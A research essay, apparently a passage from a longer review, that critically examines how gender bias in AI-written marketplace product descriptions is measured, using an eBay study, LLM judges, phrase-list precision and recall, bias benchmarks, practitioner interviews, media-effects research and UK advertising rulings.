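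GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, changed its verdict in 1.7% of cases, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 10.7%. Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and the other way only twice, while GPT-5.4 made those switches 30 and 24 times. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with slang and missing punctuation, verdicts about gender changed the least of the seven categories. They point out that these results measure stability, and that a perfectly stable judge could still be wrong.

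A judge's sensitivity to typos should matter little when it compares two models, because model-written descriptions contain few typos. It could matter a lot when the judge compares models with sellers, whose descriptions are messier. The judge might then find more bias in the sellers' text simply because of the spelling.

A bigger risk for a company is that the judge changes. If a team scores one model's descriptions with this year's judge and the next model's with next year's, any improvement in the scores could come from the new judge. Rescoring the old descriptions with the new judge would separate the effect of changing judges from the effect of changing models. Pauli and colleagues did something similar when they replaced GPT-4o with another judge, and their persuasion categories stayed in roughly the same order.

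*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to LLM judges, and agreement with other measures is only one of them. The eBay study shows why the others matter. Experts agreed with most of the GPT-4o filter's flags, but the filter had probably missed a fair number of biased descriptions.

These instruments work best together. A phrase list can run on every description, a judge can read a sample of those it didn't flag, and people can check a smaller sample from both.

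### Is 14.3% worse than 10.1%?

Stock phrases about body size appeared in 14.3% of clothing descriptions from eBay's internal model and 10.1% of those from GPT-3.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, so we can't conclude from it that eBay's model was worse.

The GPT-3.5 descriptions come from September 2023 and the others from July 2024. Sellers list different clothes in different seasons, and descriptions of a stretchy summer dress may include claims about fit that descriptions of a winter coat don't. Men's and women's clothing made up 9.8% of the first dataset and 8.1% of the second, which is direct evidence that the mix of listings changed, because the difference is far too large to be chance in samples of 50,000. By 2024, more sellers had also had time to discover the tool, and eBay may have changed its instructions to the model.

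Kelly and colleagues took the phrases from the expert reviews, and the experts had read only GPT-3.5's descriptions, so the list will probably catch more of that model's cases than another's. If so, the measured rate understates the internal model's true rate by more than it understates GPT-3.5's, and the real gap is wider than 4 points. But the change in listings could push the gap in either direction, so we can't tell from the published figures which model was worse.

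They are even weaker evidence about eBay's descriptions today. Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026, and sellers can now get a draft from photographs alone. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers have to check an instrument's validity again whenever they use it in a new context, and a new model with a new kind of input is a new context.

### Replaying the same listings

The best fix is to give every model the same inputs. If eBay kept the information sellers entered in 2023, it could run a current model on those listings and compare the results with the descriptions GPT-3.5 wrote at the time, without rerunning the old model. Any difference would then come from the system rather than from changes in the products being sold.

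"System" here means the model together with its instruction. A marketplace measuring what shoppers will see should test each model with its own instruction, while a researcher checking whether the model itself has changed should keep the instruction fixed. The photo-based tool needs a different test that uses pictures of the items, because the typed fields would skip the step where software guesses what an item is and perhaps whom it is for.

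Old listings go out of date, so it would also help to replay a recent sample. If the new model does better on both sets, the result doesn't depend on the products stocked in 2023.

The phrase list needs updating in the same way. Experts should read some of the new model's descriptions and add any new phrases they find. The researchers then have to run the combined list on both models' texts, because counting the added phrases only in the new model's texts would make that model look worse.

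Even a refreshed list will miss some cases, and it will miss different shares of them for different models. A correction for this starts from the flagged rate $f$. Multiplying it by the precision $P$ removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall $R$ adds back the missed cases:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{f \times P}{R}$$

People can estimate precision by reading some of the flagged texts. To estimate recall, they have to read some of the unflagged ones.

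Suppose a company reruns 4,000 clothing listings through an old model and a new one, then searches both sets of outputs using the old model's phrase list. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the list | 400 (10%) | 200 (5%) |
| Precision, from reading flagged texts | 100% | 90% |
| True cases among the flagged | 400 | 180 |
| Cases found in 400 unflagged texts | 12 (3%) | 60 (15%) |
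| Estimated cases among all unflagged texts | 108 of 3,600 | 570 of 3,800 |
| Estimated recall | 79% | 24% |
| Estimated true rate | 12.7% | 18.8% |

The problem has grown by almost half, though it appears to have halved when measured by the list alone. The new model has mostly stopped writing "fits most women" and started writing phrases like "a size that works for everybody".

Sampling error doesn't change that conclusion. With 400 unflagged texts per model, the 95% interval is about 11.5% to 14.7% for the old model and 15.7% to 22.4% for the new one. One person could read those 800 texts, plus 100 flagged ones from each model, in about 17 hours. The same check on the eBay descriptions would show how far to trust the 14.3% and 10.1% figures.

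### Would a standard benchmark do instead?

A company could avoid this effort if a public bias test were enough to choose a model. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running seven models through three tests adapted from existing research and three more realistic tasks, all about gender and occupation.

One standard test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The model has to say who "he" refers to, then do the same with "she" in place of "he". A model that gets "he" right more often than "she" is relying on a stereotype about physicians. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short reading passages for people learning English.

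The model that scored as least biased on a standard test was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on different realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated, so a model that did well on bedtime stories might do badly on user profiles.

With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It does show that nobody should assume a strong one. It also suggests that bedtime stories, which are at least realistic, may be a poor guide to product descriptions.

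Newer models show the same dependence on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including gender, race and caste. They scored each model by how often it chose the stereotypical option, counting only the prompts it answered. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.00 when it decided which of two people should get a role or resource, and 0.57 when it completed sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, so it mostly chose against the stereotype.

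Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes on obvious bias tests and reproduce them on subtle ones. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini show the opposite, since choosing a person for a role is the more obvious test. The averages for all seven models do too, at 0.98 for those decisions and 0.82 for completing sentences. Refusals may explain part of this, because GPT-5.4 mini declined 23% of the decision prompts and the score excludes them. Either way, a marketplace would get very different impressions of the same model depending on which test it used.

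### Why practitioners build their own tests

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models, most of them at large technology companies or AI startups. All 12 had met obstacles that kept them from using public datasets, benchmarks or tools, and no more than two of them had used any one of these instruments.

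Many practitioners doubted that the instruments measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset meant for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples contained gender keywords but weren't about gender bias. Several had trouble finding an instrument's definition of the concept it was supposed to measure. Others found wrong labels in benchmarks and stopped trusting the rest.

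All 12 had also rejected instruments for being too general. A dataset of stereotypes about race, for example, may have nothing to do with a particular product's mistakes. Many therefore built their own tests from company data, as Kelly and colleagues in effect did for eBay.

Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training. Other obstacles were unrelated to quality: some companies couldn't send customer data to an outside tool, some datasets had unsuitable licences, and some practitioners had no time to look for existing tools or datasets. One practitioner said, "usually we end up making our own thing".

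No practitioners reported rejecting an instrument because it gave unstable results, although researchers have documented plenty of instability. Harvey and colleagues suspect that practitioners discard most instruments for other reasons before they could notice the instability.

*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that some practitioners had colleagues who thought modern models were so unlikely to write openly demeaning text that measuring it wasn't worthwhile. The eBay data partly support this view, since the annotators found no toxic descriptions. But a team that checked only for toxicity would have missed everything the experts went on to find.

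Practitioners wanted numbers they could interpret and act on. One asked about a benchmark score, "when will this number become problematic?" The same question applies to eBay's 14.3%, because Kelly and colleagues don't propose an acceptable rate. Several practitioners gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix.

Another practitioner's company preferred a short list of cases that a system must pass before release, as in ordinary software testing. The practitioner wanted "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". A marketplace could easily draw up such a list. It might check that the description of a baby bottle doesn't say it is only for moms, and that the description of a size 4 dress doesn't say it fits most people.

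Models write something different each time, so each case needs many runs. If a model mentions moms in 10% of its descriptions of the bottle, a single run will pass the test 90% of the time, but thirty runs will all pass only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). Estimating how common a problem is still requires a random sample rather than a short list of cases.

Harvey and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing an instrument state the definition behind it, give evidence of its validity, and explain what high and low scores mean. They also want instruments to have separate parts, so users can replace one and check the result again. The eBay phrase list would be fairly easy to adapt this way. Another marketplace could keep the definition of a body size assumption, replace the phrases with ones from its own model, and estimate precision and recall again.

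The interviews show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 practitioners and got one interview that way, and they think the people who agreed to talk were probably those having trouble. They also chose in advance the seven qualities they asked about, including validity and specificity. Six of the seven researchers had worked on the framework from Wallach and colleagues, so it isn't surprising that they recommend it. The advice still fits what the practitioners described, especially their complaints about missing definitions.

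### When the count falls and the problem stays

Once a company has a measure, its developers will try to improve the score. They could quickly bring the rate of body size phrases to zero by blocking the 28 phrases, but "a great fit for most" would still get through. Harvey and colleagues warn that blocklists in general take few resources to run but ignore context. Blocklists can also remove harmless text, such as a group's use of a slur it has reclaimed.

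A study of children's stories shows a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt didn't specify the animal's gender. Across 23,800 stories, 57% of the animals had neutral pronouns or none, 41% were male and 2% were female.

Finkley and colleagues identified characters' gender from pronouns, using software that links each pronoun to a character. Its results closely matched their own labels on 200 stories (average F1 of 0.95).

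They compared the models with about 1,300 people who had completed nearly the same story for an earlier project. Those people all had the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or no pronoun | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Male | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| Female | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Female share of gendered animals | 25% | 8% |

Whether the models did better than people depends on the measure. The models were better at not assuming a gender, giving the animal one in 34% of stories, compared with 53% for people. The gap between male and female characters was about the same, at 29 percentage points for the models and 26 for people. But among the animals given a gender, a twelfth were female in the models' stories, compared with a quarter in people's.

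Finkley and colleagues report that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares the models' stories from all four settings with people's stories from the river setting only. Among river stories alone, the figure is closer to five times, which is still a large difference.

Rankings of individual models change in the same way. Mistral Medium was the second most neutral of the six, with 72% of its stories neutral or without pronouns, so it would score well on a test that penalizes gender assumptions. But it wrote only nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, wrote male animals in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, and even fewer female ones.

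Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to be neutral to avoid bias. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (August 2026), Walsh says the companies have "basically erased female animal characters". The explanation is plausible but untested, since outsiders can't see how companies train most of these models. Some of the neutral wording may also be ordinary English. People often call a bird "it", and in the survey they used neutral wording for birds 64% of the time.

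The lesson only partly applies to product descriptions. A story about a bear has a main character, and girls lose something if that character is never female. A description of a baby bottle doesn't need characters, so replacing "moms" with "parents" doesn't remove women from anything.

The finding that removing gendered words can leave the stereotypes in place does carry over. In the swapped-gender experiment, the classifier could usually identify which gender a description was for even with those words hidden. A developer who banned gendered words could cut their count to zero and still get descriptions that call boys' jeans the "toughest" and girls' jeans "flattering".

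A company can protect itself by keeping some of its tests away from the people who tune the model. Developers could work with half of the phrase list while a separate team scores the results with the other half. If scores improve only on the developers' half, the model has probably learned to avoid particular phrases but not the assumptions behind them. The separate team could also repeat the swapped-gender experiment with new products after each fix, because blocking a list of words won't help much on a test that covers all the other words.

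## Does such wording do harm, and is it worse than what people write?

People used stereotypes in sales copy long before language models existed, so a rate of 10% or 14% doesn't show that AI has made listings worse. Kelly and colleagues had no human-written descriptions for comparison, and they didn't test whether the wording affects readers.

### What people wrote before the models

The best evidence on human-written listings comes from Amazon. In *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, Pessach and Poblete (2024), who both worked at Amazon, analysed the titles and descriptions of about 8.9 million products in the company's catalogue. The data date from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people probably wrote nearly all of the text.

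They chose products by the words in their titles. A title with "girls" but not "boys" put a product in the girls' group, and the same rule applied to boys, women and men. Titles that named both genders, or used words such as "kids" or "unisex", counted as gender-inclusive. The study excluded products whose titles had none of these words, which were the vast majority of the catalogue.

Among the children's products, 45% were for girls, 19% for boys and 36% for both. Across all ages, 27% were for both. The published shares for adults' products add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. Since the sample leaves out every toy with a title like "wooden puzzle", the real share of neutral products must be much higher.

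Where a product title did name a gender, the text tended to follow familiar stereotypes. "Princess", "unicorn" and "jewelry" were typical of girls' products, and "dinosaur", "construction" and "superhero" were typical of boys'. Pessach and Poblete also searched the children's products for a list of soft skills. The top skills for girls included creativity, responsibility, compassion, listening and empathy. Those for boys included critical thinking, teamwork and problem solving, and those for inclusive products included curiosity and strategic thinking.

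Kelly and colleagues take these results as a sign that models reflect stereotypes already present in online retail. That seems broadly right, but the skills are weaker evidence of biased wording than they appear. Girls' toys included more dolls and boys' toys more vehicles, and a doll may well encourage empathy in any child who plays with it. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes differences in wording with differences in products, as comparing men's and women's clothing does. The search also ignored context, so "flexibility", a leading skill for boys, could describe a bendable racetrack, and "confidence", a leading skill for girls, could come from "buy with confidence". The difference between "creativity" for girls and "creative thinking" for boys also doesn't seem stereotyped.

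Comparing men's and women's products with inclusive ones shows which group is unusual. Pessach and Poblete counted mentions of occupations in adults' products. "Nurse" appeared in 13.5% of women's products, 0.9% of men's and 20.4% of inclusive ones. (These are probably percentages of the products that mention some occupation, because 13.5% of all women's products can't plausibly mention nurses.) Men's products were therefore the unusual group, because they rarely mentioned nurses. "Carpenter" appeared in 0.1% of women's products, 2.5% of men's and 0.3% of inclusive ones, so men's products were unusual here too, this time for mentioning the occupation more often.

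Neutral listings may also be useful as training data. Pessach and Poblete trained word embeddings on all the children's toy listings and then on the inclusive ones alone. A standard measure of gender bias, on which 0 means none, fell from 1.17 to 0.60. A marketplace that fine-tunes a model on old listings could try giving more weight to the neutral ones. The benefit would probably be smaller because a language model has already learned gender stereotypes from the rest of the internet.

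### No direct comparison yet

Kelly and colleagues left the comparison between AI-written and human-written descriptions to future work, and no later study of product descriptions appears to have made it. Studies of other kinds of media have made such comparisons, and their results depend on the model.

*The Face of Persuasion* (2025) compared the people shown in real advertisements with those in AI-generated ones. Men made up 64% of the people in the real ads, 59% and 62% in ads made with two AI methods, and 75% and 84% in ads made with two others.

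*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) covers four countries. When researchers asked models directly who tends to hold a given job or do a given household task, the answers roughly matched those of local people. When the researchers asked for a film or similar work with a protagonist in that role, the models' choices shifted toward men, to about the 75% male share that earlier research had found in film and television. By that measure, the models were about as biased as human scriptwriters.

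In the animal stories discussed earlier, models assumed a gender less often than people did but wrote far fewer female characters. All three comparisons count how often men and women appear. Such counts are of little use for judging a dress description, where the wearer's gender is already clear and the bias is in what the text praises.

### Giving the same form to a person and a model

eBay could make the comparison using clothing listings from before 2023, when sellers wrote their own descriptions. A current model would receive the fields each seller had entered and write its own version. Coders who didn't know which text was which would then answer the narrow questions about bodies, onlookers and attention. They might recognize the AI's style, but perhaps not often. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people picked out the AI-made advertisement only 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give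 50%.

Unlike the model, the sellers had seen the garment. Someone who can write "small stain on the left cuff" has less need to fill the space with "sure to turn heads". Adding a second human group, copywriters who see only the form, would control for this difference. If the copywriters and the model both call dresses flattering and the sellers don't, the cause is probably having to write sales prose from a few fields. If only the model does, the cause is the model itself.

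The copywriters could also repeat the swapped-gender experiment. Half of them would describe the children's jeans as a boys' pair and half as a girls' pair, with no writer seeing both. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the difference between "toughest" and "flattering" also appears when professionals write the descriptions.

The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 5% of the sellers' descriptions mention the wearer's body, against 7% of the model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about

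$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.07\times0.93)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

descriptions from each. At a minute per text, that is about 74 hours of reading. Sellers' own descriptions can be very short, so the study should report rates per 1,000 words as well as per listing.

### What exposure does to readers

Kelly and colleagues argue that descriptions could have lasting effects on people, relying partly on a review of media research. In *Gender and Media Representations* (2023), Santoniccolo, Trombetta and colleagues reviewed 87 articles and concluded that stereotyped portrayals strengthen belief in gender stereotypes and weaken women's career ambitions. They also linked objectifying portrayals to body shame, sexist attitudes and tolerance of abuse.

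The review is a good guide to the field, but we can't use it to estimate how large these effects are. Santoniccolo and colleagues note that it is neither systematic nor a meta-analysis, which would combine the numerical results of earlier studies. They cite several meta-analyses of media use and gender beliefs, which found small but consistent effects. Some results conflict, especially on men's body image and on video games. Most of the research was done in the United States, often with undergraduates, and very little of it covers non-sexual objectification.

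Karsay, Knoll and Matthes (2017), in *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, combined 50 studies with 15,100 participants to estimate how strongly use of sexualizing media is related to self-objectification, or seeing oneself as others would. The average correlation was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.23. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation that size would mean that a randomly chosen person who saw the sexualizing material had about a 61% chance of scoring higher than one who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

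Part of this evidence comes from surveys of people's media habits, which can't rule out that people who already worry about their looks seek out fashion magazines and music videos. In the surveys, general media use, a category that includes news and sport, was also related to self-objectification about as strongly as sexualizing media was. If sexualized content were causing self-objectification, the correlation should be higher for sexualizing media.

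The experiments avoid both problems, because the researchers decide who sees what and the control group sees media too. Participants typically look at pictures or videos, then complete up to 20 sentences beginning "I am", and the researchers count the answers about appearance. The average effect was about the same as in the surveys, which makes a causal effect more believable. But the experiments measure participants' state of mind just after exposure and don't show that the effect lasts. The few experiments that showed men sexualized images of other men found no increase.

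Almost all of this evidence concerns images. Karsay and colleagues sorted studies into television, print, online media, video games and music, and their print category included photographs. At least one experiment varied written material, comparing articles framed around appearance with articles framed around health, but Karsay and colleagues give no separate estimate for text. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (2002), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that women's body image was worse after they saw pictures of thin models than after pictures of average or plus-size models.

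Some findings hint that words have weaker effects than images. Santoniccolo and colleagues report that social media sites built around images or video are more often associated with poor body image than sites that also offer text. Images may also be more biased in content. Dylan Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes a study that found a male skew over four times stronger in Google Images than in the text of Google News. Neither comparison tested anything like a product description, which can address the buyer herself ("turn heads everywhere you go") in a way that a photograph of a model doesn't.

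### One sentence among many

A sceptic could say that this concern is out of proportion to a line in a product listing. Shoppers skim descriptions, photographs take up more of the page, and the modest effects above came from whole videos, magazines and games. One sentence about a flattering fit would presumably have a much smaller effect.

The usual reply is that such sentences add up. This can mean that a single reader sees them again and again. At the 14.3% rate of eBay's internal model, a woman who reads ten descriptions of women's clothing a week would see a stock phrase about body size about 74 times a year. Perhaps each one makes her a little more likely to think of her size as abnormal, or perhaps she soon stops noticing them. Karsay and colleagues' results can't show which happens, since the experiments used short exposures and the surveys measured far more than shopping.

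A tiny effect on each of millions of readers could add up to a large harm, but nobody has shown that the wording of product listings has even a tiny effect. Any harm added by AI also depends on what sellers would otherwise have written. If they would have praised flattering fits just as often, AI could add harm only in listings where the seller would have left the description blank.

Mild wording may still do harm. Santoniccolo and colleagues describe an experiment on alcohol advertisements in which people who believed strongly in gender stereotypes reported stronger intentions to coerce someone sexually after seeing slightly objectifying images of women. Highly objectifying images did not produce the same increase. This is a single surprising result about pictures, and the researchers offered their explanation after seeing it. Still, it suggests that researchers should test milder material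 directly instead of estimating its effects from extreme cases.

Such a test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could show shoppers the same dress and photographs, with or without the phrase "sure to turn heads", and measure self-objectification with a standard measure. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about a quarter the size of the average in Karsay and colleagues' meta-analysis. A second version could show each shopper thirty listings instead of one, to see whether repetition matters.

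On Beeghly's account, stereotyping can be wrong because it is disrespectful, even if studies find that it does no measurable harm. But this objection is stronger against a slur than against a suggestion that a coat is good for running errands.

### Who gains and who loses on sales

Kelly and colleagues also warn that less persuasive descriptions for one group's products might reduce sales of those products. Neither their study nor the others on persuasive language discussed earlier measured sales, so it isn't known whether the gap in calls to action affects anyone's income.

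It isn't clear whom the gap would hurt. If "order today" works, people who sell women's clothes lose some sales, and many of those sellers may be men. Men who shop for themselves face more pressure to buy things they may not want or be able to afford, which Kelly and colleagues also count as a harm.

Advertising research gives some reason to doubt that objectifying language sells. *The effect of exposure to sexual appeals in advertisements*, a 2018 meta-analysis, reports effects as $d$, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Sexual appeals had no effect on people's intention to buy (0.01) and made their opinion of the brand slightly worse (−0.22). Men liked ads with sexual appeals better than ads without them (0.27), and women liked them less (−0.38). If the same holds for wording, a marketplace that tells women they'll look sexy is using an appeal that much of its audience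 dislikes. However, a phrase like "flattering fit" is much milder than a sexual image, and people don't always buy what they intend to buy.

Evidence on clicks may conflict with this. *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace with consumers cooperation* (2023) found that consumers reinforce bias by clicking on gender-stereotyped ads. That finding supports the earlier worry about training on clicks, as Walmart did, although clicks don't always lead to sales.

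AI-written copy may sell better than human copy, regardless of any stereotypes it contains. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, people preferred the AI-made advertisement 59.1% of the time, and the preference was similar across genders. The AI ads often used aspirational language, a category that includes phrases like "turn heads". But 32% of the comments praised the ads' colours and the match between picture and text, so the wording can't be the only reason people preferred them. The buyer may also be an AI model. MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes a simulated marketplace in which AI models did the shopping. Replacing a human-written description with an AI-written one raised a product's market share by 2.69% on average.

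eBay could measure the effect on real sales by adding a call to action to some descriptions at random. Suppose that 10% of listings sell within a week, and that the phrase raises this to 10.5%. An 80% chance of detecting the change would take about 58,000 listings with the phrase and as many without. Together that is less than a quarter of the listings that sellers create with eBay's AI tools in a day.

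### What the UK's advertising rule forbids

Regulators can't wait for such experiments, so they judge whether harm is likely. In the UK, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Since June 2019, rule 4.9 of the code has banned gender stereotypes "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence".

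The rule allows most stereotypes. According to CAP's *Harm and offence gender stereotypes*, an ad may show a woman cleaning or a man fixing a car. Problems arise when it suggests that a role or trait always belongs to one gender, is the only option open to that gender, or is never found in another. Advertisers can aim a children's product at boys or girls, but they shouldn't explicitly convey that it is wrong for the other. They can also show glamorous people, as long as they don't suggest that happiness depends on an idealized body.

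At least one ruling depended on wording. In January 2020 the ASA ruled against the freelancing site PeoplePerHour for an ad that read "You do the girl boss thing. We'll do the SEO thing". (SEO is search engine optimization.) The company explained that "girl boss" referred to a book and a professional network. The ASA thought many readers wouldn't know that and would take the phrase to mean that a female boss is a novelty who needs help with technology.

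Rulings on objectification mostly concern pictures, including the ruling on the ad most like an eBay listing. In February 2022 the ASA upheld a complaint about a product page on the clothing retailer Boohoo's website. The model wore the oversized T-shirt for sale with only thong-style bikini bottoms and trainers, and two of her poses drew attention to her buttocks and crotch. Boohoo replied that the T-shirt was part of its swimwear range. The ASA said that shoppers could find it by searching for T-shirts, that the nudity had nothing to do with the product, and that the images didn't show how people would usually wear it. It found that the page objectified women and told Boohoo not to use it again in that form.

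That reasoning would apply quite well to text. The ASA compared how much attention fell on the model's body and on the T-shirt, and considered what the product was for. By the same test, praising how a maxi dress looks would be fine, but a description of a plain T-shirt that dwelt on the wearer's curves would be harder to defend.

The rule doesn't cover every listing. The ASA's *Advertising in Online Marketplaces* (2024) applies the code to businesses that sell through sites such as eBay, Etsy, Amazon and Temu, but not to people selling their own used belongings, which excludes many of the second-hand clothes on eBay. For covered listings, the ASA's *Remit classified ads and third party retail platforms* holds the seller responsible for the content and makes no exception for text drafted by the marketplace's own software. A small shop could therefore face a ruling over a sentence that eBay's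 model wrote.

The EU's AI Act offers even less. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-written descriptions may seem to pose only "minimal or limited risk" under it, and that still looks right in late 2026. The Act places its heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not on writing product descriptions. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as disclosing that a machine produced something, which wouldn't stop labelled descriptions from calling girls' jeans flattering and boys' jeans tough.

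### A likely harm or a rate

The UK test and the eBay counts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same words. The middle column of this table shows what the eBay methods would pick up, and the last column applies CAP's advice to each case. Only the "girl boss" entry is an actual ruling.

| Wording | eBay study's methods | UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Must-have for any mom" (baby bottle) | Flagged | Probably allowed, since it doesn't say that only mothers feed babies |
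| "Designed exclusively for men" (pajama pants) | Flagged | Probably allowed, though "exclusively for boys" on a toy would be riskier |
| "Toughest" for boys' jeans, "flattering" for girls' | Found by comparing many texts | Probably allowed, since neither listing mentions the other gender |
| "Order today", more often for men | Found by comparing many texts | Allowed |
| "You do the girl boss thing" | Counted only as one gendered word | Banned |

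The ASA can consider context, which a phrase list leaves out. In August 2019 it ruled against a Volkswagen ad that contrasted men on adventures with a woman in a caring role. The same day, it cleared a Buxton water ad featuring a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower, because the ad presented all three as equally driven. A program that counted stereotyped activities would have flagged both ads.

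But the contrast in the Volkswagen case was within one advertisement. On eBay, the adventurous jeans and the flattering jeans are in separate listings, often from separate sellers, and each listing could pass the ASA's test. A complaint about one page won't reveal a distributional harm like this, and a seller checking for it would have only their own listings to read. eBay has all the listings, but the UK code makes the seller responsible.
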